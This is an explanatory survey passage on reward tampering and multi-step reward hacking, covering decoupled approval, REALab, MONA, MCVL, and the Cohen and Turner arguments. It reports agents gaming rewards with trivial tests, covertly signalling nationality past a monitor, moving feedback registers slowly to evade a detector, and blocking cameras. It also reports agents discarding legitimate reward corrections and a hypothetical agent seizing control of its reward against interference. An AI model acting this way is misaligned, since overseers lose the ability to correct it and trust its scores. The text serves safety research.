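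The method also depends on a path-specific effect that, as Farquhar and colleagues show, experiments alone cannot identify beyond a single step. Nobody can observe the same user both with the recommendation and with the opinions he would have had without it. A simulation can supply the missing comparison, but the score is then only as accurate as the simulation's model of people. Even an inaccurate simulation removes the agent's incentive to influence the delicate state, as long as the imputed values do not depend on the agent's actions. However, the agent may choose badly among the actions that remain.

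## Feedback on single actions: decoupled approval and myopic optimisation

In another design, a supervisor scores actions at each step by how much they would help with the whole task, and the agent learns to take the highest-scoring action. Because the agent never plans for later reward, this design doesn't require simulating how people would have changed without the agent. Paul Christiano proposed such agents in 2014 and called them "approval-directed agents".

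Unlike an ordinary reward, approval already takes the future into account. In chess, a reward might come only at the end of the game, but a supervisor can approve of a good opening move immediately. The agent can therefore optimise *myopically*, choosing each action only for the score that action receives. The designer implements this by setting the discount factor γ on future reward to 0. A myopic agent gains nothing by reaching a position from which it could tamper later, but it can still gain from an action that corrupts the score given to that same action.

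### An action that corrupts its own score

Suppose a button adds 10 to whatever score the agent sees. The supervisor gives 1 to working and 0 to pressing the button, so an agent that works sees 1 and an agent that presses sees 10. The agent never sees the 0, because the score for pressing always arrives after the button has taken effect. The agent could instead propose each action and wait for its score before acting, but then the supervisor would have to score every action before the agent could continue.

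Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, found a way to get a similar effect without the wait. In state s, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy π. It carries out the first, a, and asks for approval of the second, the query k. The supervisor's true approval is δ(s, k), but the agent observes a score d̃, which a may have corrupted. It then changes its policy parameters θ by

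θ ← θ + α × d̃ × ∇ log π(k | s).

Here α is the step size, and the gradient ∇ log π(k | s) is the direction in which to move θ to make k more likely. A high score therefore reinforces the query and has no direct effect on the probability of the action the agent took. In the button example, the agent can observe four scores:

| Query | Score if the agent works | Score if it presses the button | Average if it does each half the time |
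|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 11 | 6 |
| Press the button | 0 | 10 | 5 |

An ordinary approval agent asks only about the action it takes, so it compares 1 with 10 and learns to press the button. The decoupled agent sees all four scores. Pressing raises both rows by the same amount, so working still scores one point higher however often the agent presses.

The general proof assumes that corruption adds an amount c(s′) that depends on the next state s′ and not on the query, so that d̃ = δ(s, k) + c(s′). The expected update is then

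E[δ(s, k) × ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c(s′)] × E[∇ log π(k | s)].

The second term splits into a product because the agent draws a and k independently. Its last factor is zero because the action probabilities must sum to 1, so increases in some are offset by decreases in others. The expected update is therefore the same as it would be without corruption, even if the supervisor does not recognise tampering.

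Under decoupled approval, the agent's actions can still affect the scores it sees. A causal influence diagram with the observed score as the utility would still contain a path from the policy to the score through corruption. The agent does not learn to exploit that path because the update credits only the queried action. Uesato and colleagues therefore argue for analysing the learning algorithm as well as the objective it appears to have. Their Q-learning version, for example, updates its estimates for frequently queried actions more often, so it has to divide the step size by the probability of the query. Without this correction, it can converge to tampering even though the feedback is the same.

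The guarantee fails for what Uesato and colleagues call *self-aggrandising* actions, which raise the score only for queries about themselves. Suppose the agent can give the supervisor a talk in favour of such talks, which adds 10 to the approval of talks and nothing to the approval of work. If the agent gives the talk with probability p, a query about the talk scores 10p on average, against 1 for work. The agent learns to give more talks if p is above 0.1 and fewer if it is below. For an ordinary approval agent, every talk would score 10 against 1 for work. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupling still helps when such actions are rare, but have not proved it. If the talk had a lasting effect, the threshold would offer less protection, because a single talk would raise many later scores.

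### Rewards made of movable blocks

Most simulators deliver the reward through a channel that the agent cannot touch, so they cannot show whether an agent would tamper with it. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) introduces a simulated three-dimensional world in which all feedback passes through *registers*, physical objects that the agent can push, carry or throw. A register usually consists of two blocks, whose distance apart along one axis represents a number. A program that plays the supervisor sets this distance, and the agent reads it.

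If the agent moves the offset block, only the next reading is corrupted, because the program then puts the block back. Moving the base block corrupts all later readings, because the program still positions the offset block relative to the base block's original place. The designers compute the true reward separately and use it only for evaluation.

Uesato and colleagues tested their agents on a task in which small apples are worth 1 each and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small ones first. They counted an episode as tampering if the score the agent read ever differed from the true score by more than 10. The approval came from a network that had already learned the task from a secure reward.

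| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Secure reward, for comparison | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning without the correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
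| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

The agent with a secure reward had nothing to gain from the register blocks, so its 6% is roughly the rate of accidents. The standard agent ignored the apples and went straight to the registers. The ordinary approval agents mostly gathered apples, but when they passed a register, they moved it to raise their score. Myopia removed the incentive to seek out the registers, and decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering.

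The detector was a neural network trained on labelled episodes, and it ended an episode when it estimated that tampering was likely. It caught every tampering episode of a standard agent that had not trained against it. The agent that trained against it learned to move each of the two blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

These results date from 2020 and come from game-playing agents in one simulator, with two training runs for most designs. The supervisor knew the task thoroughly, and each agent trained for around 100 million steps, far more than a person could score. REALab is also close to the favourable case for the theory because, as Kumar and colleagues point out, its block registers let an agent shift all its feedback by a constant but not permanently raise the score of one particular action. The agents could solve the tasks without noticing the registers,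 so the designers had to place the registers nearer the apples for agents to discover tampering at all. Kumar and colleagues regard failure in REALab as a strong warning against real use, but success as only mild reassurance.

### Short-sighted learning, far-sighted approval

Decoupled approval deals with corruption within a single step. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) to address strategies that take several steps, such as disabling a sensor now to collect undeserved reward later. They call this *multi-step reward hacking* and require that at least two of the steps be jointly necessary for the high reward, with neither sufficient alone.

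An ordinary agent in state sᵢ chooses the action aᵢ that maximises its present reward plus all the rewards it expects later:

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + … + r(s_T, a_T)].

MONA replaces the expected later rewards with a single number from an overseer:

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ).

The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer must form this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. In practice, the designer cuts each recorded episode into single steps, adds the approval to each step's reward and trains with a standard algorithm.

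In the Markov decision process with a modifiable reward function, this cuts every path from the first action to a later reward, including

A₁ → S₂ → S₃ → R₃ and A₁ → Θ₂ → Θ₃ → R₃.

Farquhar and colleagues use the path rule to prove that a MONA agent can have a control incentive on its immediate state, reward and approval, but on nothing later. This holds however the agent might raise later rewards, so the agent also has no incentive for input tampering that raises reward only at a later step. An agent that plans with its current reward function might still attempt such tampering.

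They tested the method in three environments, two of which use the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash.

| Environment | Task | What ordinary training produced |
|---|---|---|
| Test-driven development | Write ten tests for a program, then write the program | Trivial tests that a wrong program can pass |
| Loan applications | Summarise an application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Summaries that hint at nationality through their tone |
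| Camera Dropbox | Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | One box pushed in front of the camera, then both into the hole |

In the programming task, a second model scored the tests for validity and correctness but not for coverage. If good tests and trivial ones both earn 0.1, and the agent's program would pass 70% of the good tests and all of the trivial ones, the total reward over the episode is 0.8 for good tests and 1.1 for trivial ones, so ordinary training favours trivial tests. MONA trains the first step only on that step's reward, which is 0.1 for both kinds of test, so it does not favour the trivial ones.

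After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was repeating the same test ten times. For a problem that asked for a sorted list, the test was an already sorted list, and the program returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent received less observed reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. Both agents had the same supervision, so the difference came from the optimisation horizon.

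In the loan data, the applicant's finances predict the rewarded decision 70% of the time and nationality always predicts it. With +1 for a match and −1 for a miss, an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA agent averaged about 0.4, and the ordinary agent scored higher. A monitor that penalised any mention of nationality rarely flagged either agent. But when Farquhar and colleagues swapped only the nationality in each application, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's did not. The ordinary agent also signalled nationality covertly when they reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty by mistake, so the signalling was not a response to the monitor.

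Camera Dropbox is a small gridworld in which the camera ends the episode when it sees a box fall into the hole, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. With exact approval, the fully myopic agent pushed in one box as intended. As Farquhar and colleagues lengthened the optimisation horizon, the agents began to block the camera. Noisy approval made the myopic agent fail more often, so it needed a longer horizon to do well, which left a narrower range of safe settings. When blocking the camera took more boxes, a longer horizon was safe, but a designer will rarely know how many steps the simplest hack takes.

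They chose environments in which ordinary training was likely to go wrong. A fourth environment, in which two agents could collude in a series of auctions, could not test the method because the agents did not settle on collusion even under ordinary training. The two language-model tasks also last only two steps, so the evidence for longer horizons comes from the gridworld.

### What the overseer can foresee

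MONA's safety depends on keeping real outcomes out of the approval. In one variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision a frozen copy of the model made after reading the summary. The agent again learned to signal nationality through the summary's tone, because the frozen model responded to it.

Overseers can form approval in many ways between two extremes. The most cautious overseer asks whether an action would help if the overseer had to finish the task. A less restrictive one predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without watching what the agent then does. Farquhar and colleagues expect this second method to be the right choice in many cases, because judging a plan is easier than making one. An overseer could also consult a prediction market, though its traders might notice a hidden hack and correctly forecast a high reward. At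 the other extreme, an overseer who waits for the final reward and passes it back to each step is doing ordinary reinforcement learning.

The drawback of keeping outcomes out of the feedback is that the agent learns only as much foresight as the overseer has. Farquhar and colleagues prove that approval based on perfect foresight would lead to an optimal policy. They also prove that if approval measures how well an expert would do after each action, the resulting policy does at least as well as the expert. MONA can therefore outperform people, since at every step it can pick a better action than the expert would.

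But MONA would probably miss strategies that nobody recognises as good. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, which top players at first took for a blunder. An overseer would have scored that move poorly, and a MONA agent would have learned to avoid it. This would only have weakened the agent, because the rules of Go define winning exactly. Where the reward is flawed, however, an overseer cannot easily tell a brilliant strategy from one that exploits the flaw. Farquhar and colleagues thought the lost performance was not justified for the systems of early 2025, except where even rare hidden failures would be intolerable. They developed MONA for systems whose strategies people can no longer check.

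*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also accepts this performance cost and adds that a very powerful agent could still exploit approval feedback. Farquhar and colleagues agree that their theorem leaves an incentive to manipulate the source of approval, for instance by convincing a rater that an action will turn out well. Decoupled approval does not solve this problem, because a persuasively worded proposal influences the supervisor through the query itself, which breaks the assumption that corruption affects all queries equally.

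Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend limiting each step to the largest unit that people can evaluate accurately. In the programming task, the agent could still write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers, since that takes one step. Overseers can often spot such tricks more easily than strategies that span many steps, but this advantage shrinks as steps get larger.

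Liang and colleagues proposed in 2025 that raters see a simulated outcome of an AI's advice before scoring it. This makes flattery less effective and could help with some one-step deception. Farquhar and colleagues object that feedback based on outcomes allows multi-step hacking to return, as it did in their loan experiment. They prefer to keep approval based on foresight and give overseers better tools to address one-step problems. Which approach is better depends on which failure is harder to catch in a given application.

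Myopic training also doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour. A model may keep long-term aims from earlier training, or learn to plan within a single step, a risk Richard Ngo raised in his 2020 criticism of the approach. Farquhar and colleagues show that MONA can undo a habit the reward no longer supports. They began with a gridworld agent that always blocked the camera, and MONA training restored the intended behaviour. Their theorem concerns what training rewards, and a model could still pursue a hack for reasons that did not come from that training.

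In most of these experiments, the designers built in a reliable source of approval. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) instead trained one simple classifier to predict the intended behaviour and another to predict hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval.

| Training | Hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
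| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that Farquhar and colleagues released, so they are not an independent replication. The last row is a single run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. Heath attributes the low rate of intended behaviour mainly to too little training. The absence of hacking may have the same cause, since an agent that fails at almost everything has little chance to hack. Longer runs might produce competent behaviour or bring the hacking back.

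## A deep reinforcement learning test of current-reward evaluation

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) introduces MCVL, a method that filters the experiences an agent learns from, whereas decoupled approval and MONA change the feedback it receives. MCVL applies the current-reward-function objective to learning. Before the agent learns from a surprising experience, it predicts how doing so would change its behaviour and evaluates that change by its current values.

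### Forecast, score and filter

MCVL is an addition to an existing off-policy learner. The learner stores its experiences in a *replay buffer* and trains on random samples from it. Each experience is a transition (s, a, r, s′), which records a state, an action, the observed reward and the next state. MCVL also trains two neural networks that together serve as the agent's present standard. The reward model R̂ predicts the reward for an action in a state, and the value function Q estimates the total reward that will follow. A policy's run of n steps receives the score

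R̂(s₀, a₀) + γR̂(s₁, a₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹R̂(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ).

After each new transition, the agent does the following:

1. It compares the observed reward with the prediction of R̂. If they differ by less than a threshold, it stores the transition and trains as usual.
2. Otherwise, it makes two copies of its networks. It trains one on the buffer alone and the other on the buffer plus the new transition, with the same number of updates.
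3. It runs both resulting policies from the same starting states in a model of the environment, and scores them with R̂ and Q frozen at their present values.
4. If the policy trained with the new transition scores at least as well as the other, it stores the transition. If not, it discards the transition and restarts the episode.
5. It trains its actual networks, including R̂, on a sample from the buffer.

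In Opryshko and colleagues' version of rocks and diamonds, a diamond in the goal area earns 1 per step and a rock earns −1. Stepping on a switch raises the observed reward for rocks to 10. Suppose the agent has stepped on the switch and pushed a rock into the goal area. It observes 10 where R̂ predicted −1, so it runs the check. The copy that trains on this transition learns to flip the switch and fetch rocks, which the frozen R̂ still scores at −1 per step. The other copy fetches the diamond, which R̂ scores at 1 per step. The agent therefore discards the transition, even though the observed reward is much higher for rocks.

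### What the guarantee covers

The main theorem assumes that the agent's score for each of the two forecast policies is within ε of that policy's true return, the discounted sum of intended rewards. Under this assumption, the agent always discards a transition if learning from it would lower the true return by more than 2ε.

In the worst case, the agent overrates the worse policy by ε and underrates the better one by ε, so it cannot misorder two policies whose true returns differ by more than 2ε. For example, if ε is 1 and the true return is 10 without the transition and 7 with it, the agent's score is at least 9 without it and at most 8 with it, so the agent discards the transition. If the true return with the transition were 8.5, the scores could be 9 without it and 9.5 with it, and the agent might keep the transition. By the same argument, the agent never discards a transition that would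 raise the true return by more than 2ε.

The size of ε depends on the errors in the two networks. If the largest error in R̂ is ε_R and the largest error in Q is ε_Q, then

ε ≤ (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) × ε_R + γⁿ × ε_Q.

This assumes that the agent scores policies with the true dynamics of the environment and enough runs to average out chance. With γ = 0.9, n = 10, ε_R = 0.1 and ε_Q = 2, the first term is 6.51 × 0.1 = 0.65 and the second is 0.35 × 2 = 0.70. So ε is at most 1.35, and the theorem guarantees rejection only for hacks that lower true return by more than about 2.7. Running the policies for 30 steps instead of 10 would lower this threshold to about 2.1, because the score would rely less on Q, the less accurate network.

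The bound is probably pessimistic, because errors that affect both scores equally cancel. For example, an agent that overrated every policy by 5 would still rank them correctly. But ε_R is the largest error anywhere, including in states that the agent has not seen and that only a hack would reach. If R̂ happens to give high rewards there, the bound is large and guarantees little.

The theorem also concerns one transition at a time. A transition that lowers value by slightly less than 2ε can pass the check, and so can the next one. Since R̂ learns from what the agent stores, the standard used in the check can also drift. Suppose a useless button gives a bonus and lies on the way to the goal. Learning to press it does no harm by the current standard, so the agent stores the experience and R̂ learns to include the bonus. If the agent later found a way to press the button repeatedly instead of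 pursuing the goal, that behavior might by then score well under R̂.

### Seven tasks

Opryshko and colleagues tested the method on four gridworlds and three simulated robots. They took two of the gridworlds from DeepMind's 2017 collection and designed Box Moving themselves.

| Task | Intended behaviour | Source of undeserved reward |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Move a box upwards | A cell that pays 5, reached in a way that moves the box down |
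| Absent Supervisor | Reach a goal without crossing a forbidden cell | The penalty for crossing applies only when a supervisor is present |
| Tomato Watering | Keep tomatoes watered | A bucket that makes every cell look like a watered tomato |
| Rocks and Diamonds | Bring in diamonds, not rocks | A switch that makes rocks pay 10 |
| Reacher | Move a robot arm to a target | A hidden button that pays 50 once if the arm stays there for 15 steps |
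| Ant | Walk forwards on four legs | A sensor fault that pays for hard impacts at speed |
| HalfCheetah | Run forwards | A sensor fault that pays for running with the front close to the ground |

In the gridworlds, the base learner was DDQN, a form of Q-learning with neural networks. For the robots, it was TD3, a related method for continuous actions such as joint torques. The experiments compared MCVL with the base learner alone, an *oracle* that trained the base learner on the true reward, and a frozen policy that stopped learning after initial training. All four started from the same pretrained networks and data, and each ran with 10 random seeds.

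The base learners exploited the undeserved rewards. MCVL ended with true performance comparable to the oracle's on all seven tasks without access to the true reward. On the robot tasks the frozen policy did much worse, so MCVL did not succeed merely by preserving what the agent had learned at the start.

MCVL learned faster than the oracle in Box Moving, Absent Supervisor and Tomato Watering. Opryshko and colleagues suggest that discarding transitions that would change behaviour abruptly lets the agent learn in an easier order. On HalfCheetah, MCVL's average was slightly below the oracle's, perhaps because it sometimes discarded useful experience, but the difference was within the margin of error.

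They also examined a common safeguard that subtracts a penalty, λ times the distance between the agent's behaviour and a trusted policy. Suppose the trusted policy earns 50, the best honest policy earns 60 at a distance of 1, and a hack earns 500 at a distance of 3. The honest policy beats the trusted one only if λ is below 10 and beats the hack only if λ is above 220, so no value of λ works. In Rocks and Diamonds, they found no workable λ for any of the 10 seeds, whichever way they measured distance. In Absent Supervisor, a workable λ existed for 40% to 100% of seeds. They did not train agents with this safeguard, so the comparison shows only whether its objective could rank the policies correctly.

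### How much the filter contributes

Part of MCVL's success comes from pretraining its reward model on clean data. To measure this effect, Opryshko and colleagues froze the reward model after pretraining, removed the filter, and trained the policy on the frozen model's predictions instead of the observed rewards. This simpler agent matched the oracle in five of the seven tasks.

The simpler agent failed badly in Absent Supervisor, where the frozen model was inaccurate. Nine of its 10 seeds did worse than the worst oracle seed, while MCVL stayed at the oracle's level. The simpler agent also failed in Tomato Watering, but that comparison is unfair because MCVL's filter had a special world model that the simpler agent could not use. In one Ant run, the simpler agent found errors in the frozen model and drove its predicted return far above anything achievable while its true performance collapsed.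 The evidence that the filter is necessary therefore comes mainly from Absent Supervisor. Opryshko and colleagues expect the filter to matter more where a small set of initial data cannot capture the true reward.

Several variants of the filter itself, tested in Box Moving, explain why it has this form:

| Variant | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Check every transition | About as good as checking only surprising ones, but slower | Most transitions hold no surprise |
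| Discard every surprising transition | Fell short of the best policy | Some surprises are legitimate and useful |
| Compare policies before and after one update | Did not reliably prevent hacking | Behaviour changes only after the networks have come to value the hack |
| Keep bad transitions but give them a large penalty | Less effective than discarding them | The penalties stop the forecasts from learning the hack, so later checks miss it |

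The third variant shows why the agent has to forecast changes in its behaviour. By the time a single update changes the policy, R̂ and Q already assign high value to the new behaviour, so the agent has to evaluate the change in advance, using R̂ and Q from before the hack.

Early versions also failed because of how the agent compared policies. When it compared a forecast policy with its current one, the forecast sometimes scored better only because it had trained for longer, which masked the hack. Training two copies for equal lengths solved this. In Rocks and Diamonds, scoring from the present state failed because nothing could remove a rock from the goal area, so both policies received the same score. Opryshko and colleagues therefore score from the start of the episode. A real agent could make the same comparison after an irreversible action, but it could not undo the damage.

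Each check takes a lot of computation. In Rocks and Diamonds, one check takes 15,000 training updates (2 × 7,500), as many as the agent's whole training after the switch becomes available. Checking only surprising transitions keeps the total manageable. On the robot tasks, training took 1.8 times as long as with the base learner for Reacher, 3.0 times for Ant and 4.2 times for HalfCheetah.

### What the method needs

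The agent needs initial data free of hacking, since otherwise its reward model cannot distinguish the task from the hack. For the gridworlds, Opryshko and colleagues provided this data by building a safe version of each world without the source of undeserved reward. In Box Moving, 300 training steps in the safe version were enough for all 10 seeds to avoid hacking, although most had not yet learned the best policy in that version. With no such training, MCVL did no better than the base learner. Building a safe version requires knowing where the hack is. The robot tasks needed no safe version, because random movements almost never triggered the faults and so produced clean enough data. Random data works only when a hack is hard to find by accident.

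The reward model must also generalize from the initial data to the real task. Increasing the number of supervisors in Absent Supervisor from one to ten, a purely visual change, made the agent detect harmful transitions less consistently. Removing two walls after the initial training had a similar effect.

Step 3 of the method requires predicting what each policy would do. In most experiments the agent made these predictions using the simulator's true dynamics. It used a learned model only in Box Moving, where it still avoided the hack and matched the oracle. A learned model can be imperfect as long as it ranks the two policies correctly. Outside a simulator, the agent could not replace the model with trials in the real environment, because evaluating a hack that way would mean carrying it out.

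In Tomato Watering, the result depended on this model. Using the bucket is input tampering. If the agent predicted its own deluded observations, its reward model would score the apparently watered tomatoes very highly. MCVL avoided the bucket only when Opryshko and colleagues gave it a model that tracked the actual tomatoes. This fits the analysis of belief-based rewards, in which an agent avoids the delusion only if it knows that the appearances are false. Here the designers supplied that knowledge, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent would learn it.

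Finally, the filter cannot correct a flaw that the reward model has already learned. Opryshko and colleagues cite the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where an agent learned to collect boosts repeatedly instead of following the course. If R̂ learned from the initial data that boosts are valuable, a policy that circles to collect them would score well and pass the check. MCVL is better suited to new sources of undeserved reward than to a reward function that was wrong from the start.

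### Would the agent accept a legitimate correction?

The filter compares a new reward with the agent's current standard and has no information about who changed the reward or why. On the original rocks-and-diamonds board, the initial reward function wrongly gives 1 for a rock and −1 for a diamond. If the user corrects this function after an MCVL agent has learned it, the agent observes −1 instead of 1 when it pushes a rock into the goal area.

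If the agent trained on this transition, it might learn to leave the rocks alone and fetch the diamond. With γ = 0.9, and ignoring the time needed to move the objects, that plan is worth −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10 under the agent's current standard, and collecting both rocks is worth 20. The agent therefore discards the correction, and it can do so again for the same reason if the user repeats it.

The theorem does not prevent this because it covers only transitions that raise the true return by more than 2ε. Under the intended reward function, the rock plan is worth −20 and the diamond plan 10, so the correction raises the true return by 30. But the agent overrates the rock plan by 40, so ε is at least 40 and the theorem covers only improvements of more than 80. The larger the agent's error, the larger a correction must be before the theorem guarantees that the agent will accept it.

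Opryshko and colleagues do not test how the agent responds to a legitimate correction that conflicts with what it has learned. The closest experiment is a version of Box Moving in which collecting the extra 5 points does not interfere with moving the box up. The agent accepted every transition and learned the best policy, so it does not reject new rewards simply because they are new. But this reward was compatible with the old task, and corrections usually matter because they conflict with it. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that a badly calibrated starting standard can entrench bad preferences.

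*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) reports how often agents accepted or rejected updates to their rewards in a gridworld with ripe and unripe fruit. In one setting, a standard learning agent rejected about 95% of the updates, while an agent with a goal altered to make it accept updates accepted about 98%. A similar test of MCVL, with harmful and legitimate changes mixed together, would show how much the filter reduces the agent's openness to correction.

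A series of small changes could pass the filter unchecked. In the gridworlds, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the threshold for a check is 0.05. A user who wanted to reverse the reward for rocks could in principle lower it in more than 40 small steps, waiting after each one for R̂ to match the new reward. A slowly worsening sensor fault could change R̂ in the same way.

### Comparison with the two theoretical agents

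The TI-considering and TI-ignoring agents of Everitt and colleagues use a known reward function to choose actions. MCVL instead chooses which experiences to learn from, and it uses learned networks to judge them. Like the TI-considering agent, it predicts how a change would alter its later behaviour and judges the result by its current standard, which creates an incentive to preserve that standard.

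| | TI-considering agent | TI-ignoring agent | MCVL agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it chooses by its present standard | Its actions | Its actions | Which surprising experiences to learn from |
| Expected effect of a changed reward on later behaviour | Predicts it | Ignores it | Predicts it by training a copy |
| Faced with a user who will correct it | Avoids the user if the correction would lower its score | Neither avoids nor seeks the user | May meet the user, then discard the corrected rewards |
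| Faced with a switch that corrupts its reward | Avoids it | Avoids it only if stepping on it costs something | May step on it while exploring, then discard the corrupted rewards |

MCVL does not change how the agent explores, so the agent may still tamper during training. In a simulator, the agent can discard that experience and restart. But an agent that disabled a real sensor would do the damage before the filter took effect.

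However, this arrangement has an advantage for the user over the TI-considering design. The MCVL filter blocks only changes that come through the agent's experience, and nothing in the method rewards the agent for protecting the filter. A designer could switch the filter off for updates from a trusted source or replace the reward model by hand, although Opryshko and colleagues do not try this.

The simpler agent with the frozen reward model is closer to the TI-ignoring design. It scores its experience with its current reward function and learns by Q-learning, or by TD3 in the robot tasks, without considering how that function might change. If a designer replaced the frozen model, the agent would start learning from the new one and would have no reason to resist the change. The agent matched the oracle in five tasks, which suggests that scoring experience with a sound reward model can prevent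 much of the hacking without any preservation mechanism. The theory predicts this where the model is accurate and nobody needs to change it. The experiments do not include a user who changes the function during training, which is where the two theoretical agents differ most.

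## Do language-model agents tamper with their reward?

The agents that Opryshko and colleagues built contain a reward model that a designer can find, freeze and replace. A language model trained by reinforcement learning usually contains no such part. The model produces text, a grader scores it, and the training algorithm uses the score to adjust the network. In the simplest version, this is the policy-gradient update described for approval agents, in which a high score makes the model more likely to repeat an answer and a negative score makes it less likely. Once training ends, the model runs without the reward. The causal diagrams describe agents that work out which actions will bring the most reward, and researchers disagree about whether they fit a system that has only been trained with reward.

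### Why an advanced agent might seize its reward signal

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would interfere with its own reward. Their agent learns about its goal only from observations, not by inspecting a reward function, and has to infer what those observations depend on.

In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera films the box, and a program reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. Everything the agent has seen so far fits both the *distal* hypothesis, that reward is the number on the box, and the *proximal* hypothesis, that reward is the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by holding a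 piece of paper with another number in front of the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper, so the distal hypothesis is false. From then on, the agent gets the most reward by controlling what the camera sees and by stopping anyone who might interfere.

In the terms used for the rocks-and-diamonds board, this is input tampering, because the program that reads the number stays as it was. The argument depends on six assumptions:

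1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment, including the origin of its reward, at least as well as people do.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It does not start out finding the distal hypothesis vastly more plausible than the proximal one.
4. Testing the hypotheses costs little.
5. Some of the actions open to it would give it enough power to secure its reward against interference.
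6. It can beat less capable opponents, including people, in any contest that it is possible to win.

A small calculation shows how the second, third and fourth assumptions work together. Suppose the agent earns r per step by honest work, gives the proximal hypothesis probability p, and needs c steps without reward to run the test. If the proximal hypothesis is true, it can then earn 1 per step. With n steps left, the test pays when

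n > c × (1 + r / (p × (1 − r))).

With r = 0.5 and c = 1, an agent that gives the proximal hypothesis a probability p of 1% should run the test if it has more than 101 steps left. If p is one in a billion, it needs about a billion steps left. An agent that cares about only the next five rewards should run the test only if p is above 25%.

Cohen accepts that the argument fails in some of these cases. For a chess program, the hypothesis that reward comes from winning is far simpler than the hypothesis that the program runs on a computer on Earth whose scoring it could alter, so the third assumption fails. The fourth fails for a short-sighted agent, because an experiment uses up too much of the time it cares about.

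Warning the agent about the paper does not obviously help. Suppose a supervisor covers the camera during training and presses a button that means "this reward does not count". The agent's experience still fits a slightly amended proximal hypothesis, that reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. Cohen thinks enough such warnings might make the proximal hypothesis too complicated for the agent to consider, and would like researchers to test this.

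Scoring plans with a current reward function does not rule out tampering either. If the agent learned that function from past rewards, the data fit a function that tracks the box and one that tracks the camera equally well. An agent gains nothing by holding up the paper if its function tracks the box, but if its function tracks the camera, it will hold up the paper and have no incentive to change the function.

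### Why training might not produce a reward seeker

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that deep reinforcement learning will probably not produce agents whose main aim is reward. He calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward.

In his example, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can, and each press strengthens whatever computation led to it. The robot was attending to the trash, so its trash-seeking grows stronger. If it later learns that the button causes these updates, that knowledge alone gives it no motive to press the button, because it has never acted for the button's sake. It can also foresee that pressing would teach it to press more and that less trash would then reach the can, so it leaves the button alone.

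The last step is the reasoning of a TI-considering agent, except that the robot protects a disposition that training has left in its network instead of an explicit function. The same drawback applies. In Turner's essay, Quintin Pope remarks that the AI would probably want control of the button after all, to keep anyone from changing its values in a way it would not endorse. So an agent that does not care about reward may still tamper with it, for the same reason that the TI-considering agent avoids its user.

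One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner answers that it selects just as strongly for anything that coincides with reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal that is the only red object, training favours heading for red objects exactly as much as seeking reward. He also points out that evolution selected for reproductive fitness and produced people who mostly do not pursue it.

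Another objection is that theorems guarantee that some learning algorithms find the policy with the highest reward. Turner replies that these theorems assume very thorough exploration, under which a person would be certain to cross the world eventually to take the most rewarding drug. An agent in the real world cannot try everything, and many things it might try would destroy it.

Turner later added that the essay concerns policy-gradient algorithms such as PPO, which adjust a policy directly from reward. He expected capable agents to care about reward to some degree, as some people do, and had not analysed training that starts from a language model. The robot in his example had no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen, whereas a language model's pretraining text already covers rewards, graders and cheating. If the model reasons about what the grader will accept and its answer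 scores well, the update strengthens that reasoning along with everything else that led to the answer.

### Where the two arguments part

Cohen and Turner both start from the fact that the rewards an agent has received fit several goals equally well. Cohen's agent is unsure which goal is its own and experiments until it finds out, but Turner's has already settled on something that went along with reward, such as trash in the can, so it has no uncertainty about its goal to investigate.

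Cohen replied to Turner's argument in the interview. He imagines an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, 50 rounds of each. To do well, it has to work out in the first few rounds what counts as success, so it must treat some observation, such as the on-screen score, as evidence about its goal. The agent can interfere with that observation, whatever one calls it. Cohen also doubts that a system could earn far more reward than any person without trying to. He considers evolution a slow and crude optimiser that could not prepare people for sperm banks before these existed. A training algorithm with a model of the world, by contrast, can test a policy on situations that have not yet happened.

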